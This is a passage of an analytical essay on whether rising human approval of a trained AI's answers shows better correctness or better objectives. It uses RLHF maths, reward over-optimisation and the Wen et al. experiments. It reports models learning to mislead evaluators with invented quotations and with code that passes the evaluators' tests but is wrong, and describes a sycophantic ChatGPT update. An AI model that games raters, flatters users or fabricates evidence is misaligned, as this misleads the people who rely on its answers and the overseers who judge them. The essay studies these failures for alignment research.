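# What rising human approval can and cannot certify about an AI system's objectives

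## Approval, correctness and objectives

Developers often train AI systems on human judgements of their outputs, then use more human judgements to decide whether the training worked. Suppose a company has adapted a language model to answer medical questions. It shows reviewers the model's answers to the same 100 questions from before and after a round of training. The reviewers read carefully, but they are not clinicians. They approve 60 of the earlier answers and 80 of the later ones. A safety lead at the company, or a hospital considering the product, might then have to decide what the extra 20 approvals show.

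Although the figures are invented, the problem is real. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, illustrated it with health advice. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, seemed to have enough knowledge about illness to give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, yet by default it tended to write like a random internet user. Cotra asked how people with less knowledge of illness than the model could get its best advice and tell whether they had succeeded. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used the same example and cautioned that such a model has memorised more medical research than any one clinician, but also a good deal of outdated and debunked research and uninformed social media posts.

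The higher approval could mean that the model now draws on the better material, or that its answers became longer, warmer or more confident in tone. A reviewer without medical training can judge tone and clarity but may be unable to spot a wrong dose.

### How training on human ratings works

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a learned prediction of human ratings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled it up to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. Reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error and can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people can feasibly watch and rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people judge a small sample of the behaviour, trained a second network to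 predict those judgements, and used the predictions in place of human ratings.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. From these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. They fitted it so that the gap between two answers' numbers predicts which one a contractor will prefer:

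P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives answer A a chance of about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%. In the last step, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts from the version that imitated the contractors, because optimizing the score without limit leads the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

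*CleanRM* (2026) still describes training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning as the standard pipeline. It notes that developers can also train a reward model on ratings of single answers, which is closer to the approve-or-reject verdicts in the medical case. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that developers of commercial systems usually keep updating the ratings and the reward model rather than running the process once, and that some of the ratings now come from other AI models. The training score can also draw on sources other than human ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several considerations behind ChatGPT's reward signals, including, as separate items, whether the answers are correct and whether users like them.

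The formula for the reward model contains no term for whether an answer is right. If contractors consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that scores the confident answer higher fits its data perfectly. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that raters respond at random 10% of the time. This accounts for slips of attention but not for mistakes that raters share, because a shared mistake looks the same as a preference in the data. They also designed the method for tasks in which people can at least recognise the behaviour they want, even if they cannot demonstrate it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. It is doubtful whether raters can recognise correct advice on whether two drugs interact.

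### Correctness, ratings and the training score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are often conflated under the term "human feedback". Each is a numerical score for an answer to a given question. R* measures what the developer actually wants, such as correctness. R^human is the rating people give in practice, typically from one person working under time pressure. R^train is the score used in training, an automatic approximation of R^human. In the medical case, these are the soundness of the advice, the reviewer's verdict and the reward model's score.

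R^train, R^human and R* can diverge in two ways. If the reward model predicts the reviewers' judgments badly, training produces answers that score well but that people dislike. Wen and colleagues consider this the less harmful failure, since people can reject an output they see is bad, and an approval rate from real reviewers will expose the problem. But the reviewers themselves may misjudge the answers. Then R^train and R^human agree but both differ from R*, and asking the same reviewers again does not reveal the error. Wen and colleagues designed their experiments to test whether ordinary RLHF causes this second failure.

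Someone has to establish R* too. Wen and colleagues say that experts with no time limit usually do this, often several together, and that it costs too much for large-scale training. Strictly, an output is correct if it does what the task asks, whatever any rater thinks, so even a panel of specialists can only estimate correctness. Doctors, for example, have agreed on treatments that later turned out not to work. The estimate is still useful because the training score imitates the verdicts of hurried non-specialists, and specialists working slowly are less likely to make the same errors.

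Approval also reflects the judgment of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their contractors were not the customers who had written the prompts, so a contractor could misread what a customer wanted. They say their training aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, and make no claim about human values in general. A rise from 60 to 80 approvals among one company's reviewers likewise reflects only those reviewers' preferences, and patients might have approved different answers.

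### What an objective is

An AI system's objective is what its behaviour is organised to bring about across situations, including untested ones. This makes it a property of the system, whereas approval and correctness are properties of outputs. If the medical model's objective were to give correct advice, it would still favour correct answers when the question was unusual, when a wrong answer would please the user more, and when nobody was going to check.

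Good performance on a test does not establish what a system's objective is. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine a system that learns to find doors in training mazes where every door is red. A system that heads for doors and a system that heads for red things earn identical scores there, and only a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors would tell them apart. Poor performance is also ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, distinguish having the capabilities a task needs from using them for that task. A model that gives a wrong dose may lack the knowledge to give the right one, or it may have that knowledge and fail to use it.

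A system's objective can also differ from its training score. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, "if it optimizes for anything at all". They offer human evolution as an analogy. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet some people decide not to have children. Once training ends, the score no longer influences what the system does, and its behaviour comes from whatever structure training left in the network.

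The company in the example wanted sound medical advice but trained its model on a prediction of what reviewers would prefer, and the resulting model may pursue neither. Hubinger and colleagues call the mismatch between the developer's intention and the training criterion the *outer* alignment problem, and the mismatch between the criterion and the model's own objective the *inner* alignment problem. Better reviewers would help with the outer problem but would not by themselves guarantee anything about the inner one.

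All of this assumes that the system has an objective, and it may not. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do it; the designer did the searching. They call a system an "optimiser" only if it searches internally for options that score well on some explicitly represented criterion, and they stress that a trained network need not be one. The definition of an objective above is looser, since behaviour might serve an outcome without any explicit search, but a trained network may not have an objective in that sense either. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define a system's goals as the outcomes it favours when it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether those outcomes will follow. They leave open how far existing networks do this implicitly. *The behavioral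 selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions another view, on which reward "chisels" a combination of context-dependent patterns into a model. A medical model of that sort might rely on the research literature when a question reads like an exam and tend to reassure when the user sounds frightened, with no single aim behind both.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, an observer measures how well a formal model of an agent fits the system. One of their reasons is that it is unclear how an observer would distinguish wanting to win a tennis match from wanting to win it by a certain margin. Likewise, "give correct advice" and "give the advice in current guidelines" would both fit most of what a good medical model does. This objection seems stronger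 against fine distinctions between objectives than against coarse ones. A hospital does not need to know which of two nearly identical descriptions fits better, but it does need to know whether the model will keep to correct answers when pleasing answers differ from them. If the system has no stable objective, the hospital still has to ask that question, but separately for each kind of situation.

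### Three claims, and what it takes to certify them

Someone who reports the rise from 60 to 80 approvals might be making any of three claims.

The most modest claim that rising approval can support is that people now like the outputs more. Because this claim is about approval itself, approval is direct evidence for it, provided that the reviewers do not know which answers come from the newer model, the questions are comparable, and some of the reviewers are people whose ratings played no part in the training. Ouyang and colleagues took this last precaution.

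A stronger claim is that the outputs are correct more often. Supporting this claim requires either a way to check answers without relying on the same reviewers, or good reason to think these reviewers can tell right answers from wrong ones on these questions. The approval rate provides neither. How much of a rise in approval can come from errors that reviewers miss depends on how often they approve correct and incorrect answers.

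The strongest claim is that the system pursues correctness. A better record on a set of medical questions does not establish this, even with a perfect answer key, because a system that pursued approval would also answer correctly wherever reviewers could catch mistakes. The claim needs evidence from situations where the two aims lead to different answers, or evidence about the system's internal workings, and both are hard to get. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems, and that a system with the wrong goals could behave well when doing so served those goals. Ouyang and colleagues had a similar difficulty measuring honesty, which depends on how a model's outputs relate to its beliefs. They had no way to infer those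 beliefs, so they measured the truth of the model's statements instead and acknowledged that this was a substitute.

A system that pursues correctness will not necessarily give correct answers or win approval. It might often be wrong because it lacks knowledge, and reviewers might dislike its answers because they are blunt.

Evidence can support or certify each claim. It *supports* a claim if it gives some reason to believe it more. It *certifies* the claim if it justifies it well enough for people to rely on it without a further check. Bowman and colleagues aim for something like certification. They want a technique that gives non-experts enough "justified confidence" in their own supervision that they no longer need the experts. How much justification is enough depends on the use. A company choosing which of two draft models to test further can reasonably act on support alone, but a hospital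 that lets a model answer patients unsupervised is treating the evidence as certification. More evidence of the same kind may not turn support into certification. Another 1,000 verdicts from the same reviewers would make the estimate of the approval rate more precise but would not rule out a mistake that all the reviewers share.

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and automated evaluations generally looked good, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. Three days later it began to withdraw it because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and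 encouraged impulsive actions. User ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down, as OpenAI notes, usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI had relied on user approval to settle its testers' concern, which could not be resolved by the trial. It later described the release as "the wrong call" and committed to blocking future launches over qualitative warnings even when user trials look good.

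## What a rise in approval is made of

An approval rate mixes correct outputs that raters approve with incorrect outputs that they approve by mistake. Three numbers determine it: p, the share of outputs that are correct; t, the true positive rate, or the share of correct outputs that raters approve; and f, the false positive rate, or the share of incorrect outputs that raters approve. Of all outputs, a share p·t is correct and approved, and a share (1 − p)·f is incorrect and approved. The approval rate A is therefore

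A = p·t + (1 − p)·f

This equation follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any raters and any task with right and wrong answers. Epidemiologists use the same equation to relate the share of positive tests to the share of people infected. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers.

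### Several routes to the same approval rate

Suppose half of the medical model's earlier answers were correct, and the reviewers approved 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones. Out of 100 answers, they would have approved 40 correct and 20 incorrect ones, which gives the 60 approvals in the example. At least four different changes could raise approvals from 60 to 66, a smaller rise than the company saw.

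| What changed | p | t | f | Correct and approved | Incorrect and approved | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| More answers are correct | 65% | 80% | 40% | 52 | 14 | 66 |
| Reviewers recognise more of the correct answers | 50% | 92% | 40% | 46 | 20 | 66 |
| Errors are harder to spot | 50% | 80% | 52% | 40 | 26 | 66 |
| Fewer answers are correct, and errors are much harder to spot | 45% | 80% | 54.5% | 36 | 30 | 66 |

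Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell these apart. In the bottom row the model has become worse at medicine and more popular with its reviewers. The change in approval splits exactly into three parts, where t and f are the rates before training, p′ is the share of correct answers afterwards, and Δ means "change in":

ΔA = (t − f)·Δp + p′·Δt + (1 − p′)·Δf

In the bottom row, the loss of correct answers costs two points of approval and the more convincing errors add eight.

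Approval can also understate progress. If t and f stay fixed at 80% and 40%, each extra correct answer adds only 0.4 approvals on average, so six more approvals mean 15 more correct answers. Statisticians call the difference t − f Youden's J. When it is zero, raters approve correct and incorrect outputs equally often, so their approval carries no information about correctness. Lee and colleagues also show that the raw approval rate overestimates p when p is below f / (f + 1 − t) and underestimates it when p is above that threshold. With the reviewers' original rates, the threshold is two-thirds, so they would overrate a model that is correct less often than that and underrate a more accurate one.

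If t and f are available, the equation can be turned round:

p = (A − f) / (t − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. It recovers the 50% and the 65% in the first two rows of the table. But estimating t and f requires a sample of outputs already known to be correct or incorrect. In one case that Lee and colleagues calculate, with t at 90%, f at 30% and approval at 30%, it takes about 200 such outputs to bring the confidence interval for p below ten percentage points, even with unlimited verdicts on other outputs. Lee and colleagues also treat human judgement as the truth when they measure an automated judge, which is reasonable for their purpose but would be circular if the humans were being tested.

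### A floor under correctness

A company may not know f exactly but may have good reason to think it stays below some value. Suppose its reviewers approve at most 40% of incorrect answers, and so reject at least 60%. If they approve 66 answers in a batch of 100, they reject 34. The batch can then contain at most 34 / 0.6, or about 57, incorrect answers, so at least 43 must be correct.

The general version follows from the approval equation. Since t cannot exceed 1, A is at most p + (1 − p)·f, and rearranging gives

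p ≥ (A − f) / (1 − f)

The right-hand side gets smaller as f grows, so a floor calculated from the highest possible f also holds for every lower f. If the highest possible f is 55% instead of 40%, the floor under correctness falls from 43% to 24%. If f could be as high as 66%, there is no floor, because the reviewers could have given all 66 approvals to a batch with no correct answers. With no limit on f, approval can't be used to infer anything about p. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that marks every answer correct and so reports perfect accuracy for any model.

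This arithmetic treats the rates as exact, but with 100 answers, a difference of six approvals could easily be chance. A company would need a larger sample before asking what caused it.

A higher floor also doesn't show that the model improved. With f capped at 40%, 60 approvals mean that at least 33% of the answers were correct, and 66 approvals mean that at least 43% were. But correctness could still have fallen from 60% to 43% if the reviewers made no mistakes in the earlier round, then approved every correct answer and 40% of the incorrect ones in the later round. To show that correctness rose, the company has to limit both error rates in both rounds.

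Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, used this kind of reasoning early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when nobody knew how accurate the tests were. He assumed that they detected between 70% and 95% of infections and calculated the range of infection rates compatible with the results. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) makes the general point that if a test's error rates are known only to lie within some set, the analyst can only bound the true share. The bounds are wider than necessary if the analyst ignores the relationship between the two error rates that the data imply.

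The same method applies to the medical reviewers. If t lies between 75% and 85% and f between 35% and 45% in both rounds, then 60 approvals are compatible with 37.5% to 62.5% correct answers, and 66 approvals with 52.5% to 77.5%. The ranges overlap, so correctness may have fallen. The company's actual rise to 80 approvals would be more informative, because it requires at least 87.5% correct answers under the same assumptions. That would mean correctness rose, provided that t and f stayed in those ranges after training.

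### Why the old false positive rate does not carry over

The raters' error rate, f, depends on which errors the model makes, so a value measured once may not hold later. Diagnostic tests have a similar problem because their error rates depend on who takes them. Stoye notes that researchers have challenged the textbook assumption that a test's accuracy is constant, and that COVID-19 tests may miss more infections among people without symptoms.

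Suppose the 50 incorrect answers before training were 25 glaring errors, which reviewers approve 10% of the time, and 25 subtle ones, which they approve 70% of the time, so f = 40%. Training then removes ten of the glaring errors. If the model now answers those ten questions correctly, p rises to 60% and approval rises to 67%. If it makes subtle errors on them instead, p stays at 50% and approval rises to 66%. The reviewers are as careful as before in both cases, and the approval rates differ by only one point.

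The false positive rate f rises in both cases, to 47.5% if the model learned the answers and to 52% if it only made its errors less visible. A rising f therefore doesn't prove that training has gone wrong, since a model that loses its easy-to-spot errors will have mostly hard ones left. But an evaluator who kept using the old 40% in the correction formula would estimate that 67.5% of the answers were correct in the first case and 65% in the second, when the true shares were 60% and 50%. The estimate is 7.5 percentage points too high in the first case and 15 points too high in the second, where accuracy did not improve.

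Fiedler found large differences of this kind between two ordinary models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. A larger model, Mistral Large, then read their reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct option. On engineering questions, the judge approved 47.6% of Gemma's answers and 38.3% of Qwen's, although the two models were almost equally accurate (39.3% and 38.0%). Most of the gap came from false positives, because the judge approved about 36% of Gemma's incorrect answers and 20% of Qwen's.

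On biology questions, approval rates ranked the models in the wrong order. Gemma was right more often, 76.6% to 71.8%, but the judge approved 69.9% of its answers and 82.6% of Qwen's. Here the main cause was the difference in true positive rates, since the judge rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Fiedler then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to both models, using error rates estimated on Qwen. This increased Gemma's apparent deficit from about 13 points to 33, when Gemma was really about five points ahead.

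The judge in this study was a language model, and neither of the models being compared had trained on its verdicts. The results therefore show that error rates can differ sharply between two systems, so a rate measured on one should not be applied to another without a check. They do not show that training on approval raises f. Wen and colleagues tested that directly with human raters, by comparing results before and after training. There is also a theoretical reason to expect f to rise, because training favours whatever scores well, including errors that do.

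### How optimisation finds the errors

Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection favours outputs that score well on the measure in use. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) illustrates its effects with an example small enough to check by hand. A model can answer a prompt in three ways. Each answer has a true quality, which is the probability that it is acceptable, and a spurious feature, which is unrelated to quality but rewarded by the training data. The score used in training is 60% quality and 40% spurious feature.

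| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before any optimisation, answers with higher scores tend to be better, because answer 1 beats answer 2 on both score and quality, and answer 3 is too rare to change the trend. The mean score is about 0.55 and the mean quality about 0.74. But answer 3 has the highest score, so if the model always gives the top-scoring answer, the mean score rises to 0.64 and the mean quality falls to 0.40.

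Gans models training as multiplying each answer's probability by e^(score/λ) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller λ means more pressure. At λ = 0.05, the model has mostly switched from answer 2 to answer 1, and quality has risen to about 0.86. Quality falls to 0.78 at λ = 0.01 as answer 3 becomes common, and keeps falling towards 0.40 as λ shrinks further. The mean score rises throughout, but from λ = 0.05 onwards it gains less than 0.03 while quality loses more than half its value.

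If the score accurately predicts what reviewers approve, answer 3 is an error that reviewers like. It made up 2% of the original outputs, so it would have had little effect on reviewers' error rates measured before training. After heavy optimisation, it makes up nearly all the outputs they see. So f has to be measured on a sample of the trained model's outputs, with a fresh sample after each substantial round of training.

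The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law is too sweeping, because a flaw in a measure matters when it changes which outputs score highest, and not every flaw does. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score which is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks the outputs perfectly, so choosing the top scorer does no harm.

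*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes mathematical results that connect the effect of optimisation to the extremes of two distributions, output quality and scoring error. An output can get a very high score because it is very good or because its score contains a large error. If exceptional quality is more common than extreme error, strong optimisation remains useful. As extreme errors become more common relative to exceptional quality, further optimisation first stops helping and then does harm. Ordinary outputs provide little evidence about which case applies, because extremes are rare among them.

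### Experiments on over-optimised reward models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran the best-known experiments on this in 2022. Collecting new human ratings at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a large fixed reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold score first rises roughly with √K, where K measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original, and then declines. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the effect appears both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n does not change the model,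 so the decline cannot be specific to the training algorithm.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink each time. The survey also calls the 2022 result proof of Goodhart's law, which is too strong for an experiment with one artificial standard of quality. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is more careful, noting that the experiment's "ground truth" was itself a reward model, which limits any inference to deployed systems.

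Another reason for caution in applying the result to approval is that the gold model stood in for the human raters, so a falling gold score corresponds to *falling* human approval. This is a gap between training score and human ratings, which Wen and colleagues consider less harmful than the gap between ratings and the truth. Approval that rises while correctness falls is an example of the second gap. The same mechanism should operate there, because human approval is also an imperfect measure, but this is an argument by analogy that the 2022 experiments did not test.

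Aouad and colleagues asked how much of the improvement depends on the amount of preference data. They had a gold model with 70 billion parameters compare pairs of answers, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, and used the proxies to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Their theory says that the achievable gain grows roughly as

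√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. With few comparisons, moving further from the original model stops paying, and beyond roughly K = log M a developer risks optimising the proxy's mistakes. More data raises the limit very slowly: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by about 40%.

The experiments support the slow growth better than they support the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M fit about as well as its square root, with no statistically significant difference. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better. The pattern held when the researchers added enough random noise to change about a third of the preference labels, but this result does not extend to errors that most raters share. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual training of the model to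 future work.

As a proxy score rises, real quality can stay flat, fall from the start, or rise and then fall. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run for legal reasoning in which the proxy rewarded surface features of the answers. Over about 15,000 scored outputs, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, as did the correlation between the two. Wahi shows, with an exact calculation on five possible outputs, that the path depends on which outputs the score overrates. When it overrated two rare, poor outputs, selection raised true quality from about 0.31 to 0.68 before driving it towards 0.10. When it overrated a poor output that was already common, true quality fell from the start.

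A company that revises its prompts until reviewers are happy is also optimising for approval, even if it never changes the model's weights. Wahi describes a production system in which an automated process rewrote a model's instructions and a language model judged the results. One rewrite raised the pass rate for the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change. This is a single case from Wahi's own earlier work, but it is close to the fourth row of the medical table, where approval rises because errors look more like correct answers.

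### When approval is the aim

For some tasks, the person's approval is the only standard of success. Examples are naming a boat, choosing a colour scheme for a kitchen and writing a funny verse for a friend's birthday card. If the person who wants the output is also the rater, an output is correct exactly when she approves of it. Then t is 100%, f is zero, and the equation reduces to A = p, so a rise in approval is a rise in success.

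Optimisation is also safer here. Gans proves that if the training score equals true acceptability, optimising for it increases the share of outputs above any quality threshold, with no point after which further optimisation makes the outputs worse. A learned prediction of someone's taste can still be wrong, but her own verdicts will show the error.

Most systems learn from the pooled ratings of many people with different tastes, so overall approval can rise while some users become less satisfied. Suppose 60 of 100 users like short poems and 40 like long ones. A model that chooses the length at random pleases each user half the time. If training on their pooled approval teaches it always to write short poems, approval rises from 50% to 60%, but the 40 users who like long poems never get one. When tastes differ or change over time, Gans favours keeping a model that can produce varied outputs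 and selecting among them for each user. This works only if the system can learn what each user wants and has the resources to generate several candidates.

Few tasks are purely a matter of taste. A eulogy should please the family and also get the dead person's career right. A travel plan can suit someone's idea of a holiday but include a train that does not run on Sundays. A single approve-or-reject verdict combines taste and accuracy, so it is better to ask raters separately about the parts on which they are the authority. Patients' approval can then settle whether the tone of medical advice improved, but whether the dose is right has to be checked another way.

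Even in matters of taste, "approval" could mean someone's first reaction or their judgment after living with the result. Ratings used for training are usually closer to the first reaction. That may be all there is to measure for a joke, but for a tattoo design, the judgment a month later matters more. Someone may enjoy reading praise for their business plan, then wish they hadn't received it after the plan loses them money. This difference between early and later approval is part of why the flattering GPT-4o update was a failure, even though users in the trial liked it.

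The approval equation applies to this difference too, with the later verdict in place of correctness. Suppose users approve 80 of 100 designs at once. A month later they still like 50 of those and have come to like five of the 20 they rejected, so they now approve 55. They had initially approved 50 of those 55, a true positive rate of 91%, and 30 of the 45 they ended up disliking, a false positive rate of 67%. A model trained on first impressions could raise immediate approval by producing more designs that users like at first but later dislike.

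Later verdicts have their own faults. People forget, talk themselves into liking what they have paid for, and pick up opinions from friends. They may also get used to a style the system keeps producing, so that approval rises because their taste has moved towards the system's output. It is also unclear how much time and information people need for adequate reflection, and the amount probably differs between a birthday verse and a tattoo. A developer who claims success on a task of taste should therefore say in advance whose approval counts and when to ask for it. If the claim concerns lasting satisfaction, the developer has to ask some of the same people again later.

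## Cases where approval rose without correctness, and the dispute over them

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether RLHF can raise approval without raising correctness. They trained language models on tasks with known answers and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. In all three set-ups, approval rose while correctness hardly changed. Other researchers have since found problems in the training code that make the result a poor guide to well-run RLHF, although the human measurements are still valid. The evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew and from studies of people who talk to flattering chatbots.

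### The reading and programming experiments

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). Three to five people, working without a time limit, had settled the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues reduced the four options to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 automatic tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

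The reading experiments used Llama 2 and the programming experiments used DeepSeek Coder, both small models with about seven billion parameters. The models were first trained to imitate example answers, then trained with reinforcement learning to score higher. One reading set-up used a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of arguments about passages of this kind. Another used a general reward model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter prompts and compare two models' answers.

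Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they designed a reward that imitated how people checked programs. People in the pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and only 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

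People then judged outputs for 250 questions from each dataset. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, after rejecting ten candidates who did badly in a practice round, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model. These evaluators had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know which model had produced an output. An output counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

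| Set-up | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

We can use the approval equation to estimate where the extra approvals came from. An evaluator errs by approving an incorrect output or rejecting a correct one. If correctness stayed exactly the same, the share of outputs that were incorrect and approved grew by half the sum of the changes in approval and error, and the share that were correct and approved grew by half the difference. In programming, about 14 more outputs per 100 were incorrect and approved, and the number of correct programs approved did not change. In reading with the general reward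 model, evaluators approved about eight more incorrect answers and one more correct answer per 100.

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators approved about 11 more incorrect answers per 100 and about five fewer correct ones. Approval therefore rose by six points, while their judgement worsened by more than that. After training they were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Each point of improvement in correctness would shift the estimates of 11 and five by only half a point.

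Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong, so it did not rise merely because the trained model had answered the easier questions correctly. The percentages in the last column are therefore not the overall false positive rates needed for the approval equation.

The sample behind that column is fairly small. Wen and colleagues first drew 200 questions, half that both models answered correctly and half that both answered incorrectly. They added 50 on which the models differed, then reweighted the results to represent the full set. The false positive rates are therefore based on about 100 questions per set-up. Chance would typically move the difference by about seven points in samples of that size, but the observed rises were between 18 and 24 points.

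Most evaluators made more errors on the trained model's answers (71% and 76% in the two reading set-ups, and nine of the ten programmers), so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result either. People also put in at least as much effort with the trained model. Readers used the full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

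### How the outputs misled people

Both reading models invented evidence, but the trained model did so more convincingly. The untrained model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer it was defending. In one case about open-access publishing, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics presented as quotations, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also selected real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which made checking against the source less useful.

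The trained model also contradicted itself less often. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, which gave evaluators an easy reason to reject its answer. After training, the remaining errors were more often subtle mistakes about cause and effect.

In programming, the trained model's incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's typically failed the first. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on their tests. They contained fewer of the snippets that experienced programmers check first, such as a line that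 might read past the end of a list.

Most of this seems unsurprising, because training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests and people then judged the programs with a few simple tests. The evaluators' tests were different from those used in training, though, so what the model learned carried over to real people. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations, but it did little better than guessing on these outputs.

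As a control, Wen and colleagues trained versions of the models on correctness itself and had people judge the outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, so the reinforcement learning code could improve the models. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect scores. They conclude that flaws in the training score caused the misleading outputs.

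The programming control supports this better than the reading control. Evaluators became more confident and better calibrated about the programs. In the reading control, however, the reward ignored the argument, and the arguments were unconvincing. Many evaluators marked themselves unsure, which counted as not approving. The weak arguments alone may explain why fewer people were misled. A developer who looked only at approval would have seen little or no progress, even though the model had become more accurate.

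### What was wrong with the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, challenges the claim that these results came from standard RLHF. The three had planned to build on the experiments and became suspicious while rerunning them. They presented the paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

Chandna and colleagues object mainly to the reading task. The training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to settle the questions, and it judged them insufficient in 88.6% of training cases and 86.4% of validation cases. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the story. An appendix to Wen and colleagues' paper lists the same inputs.

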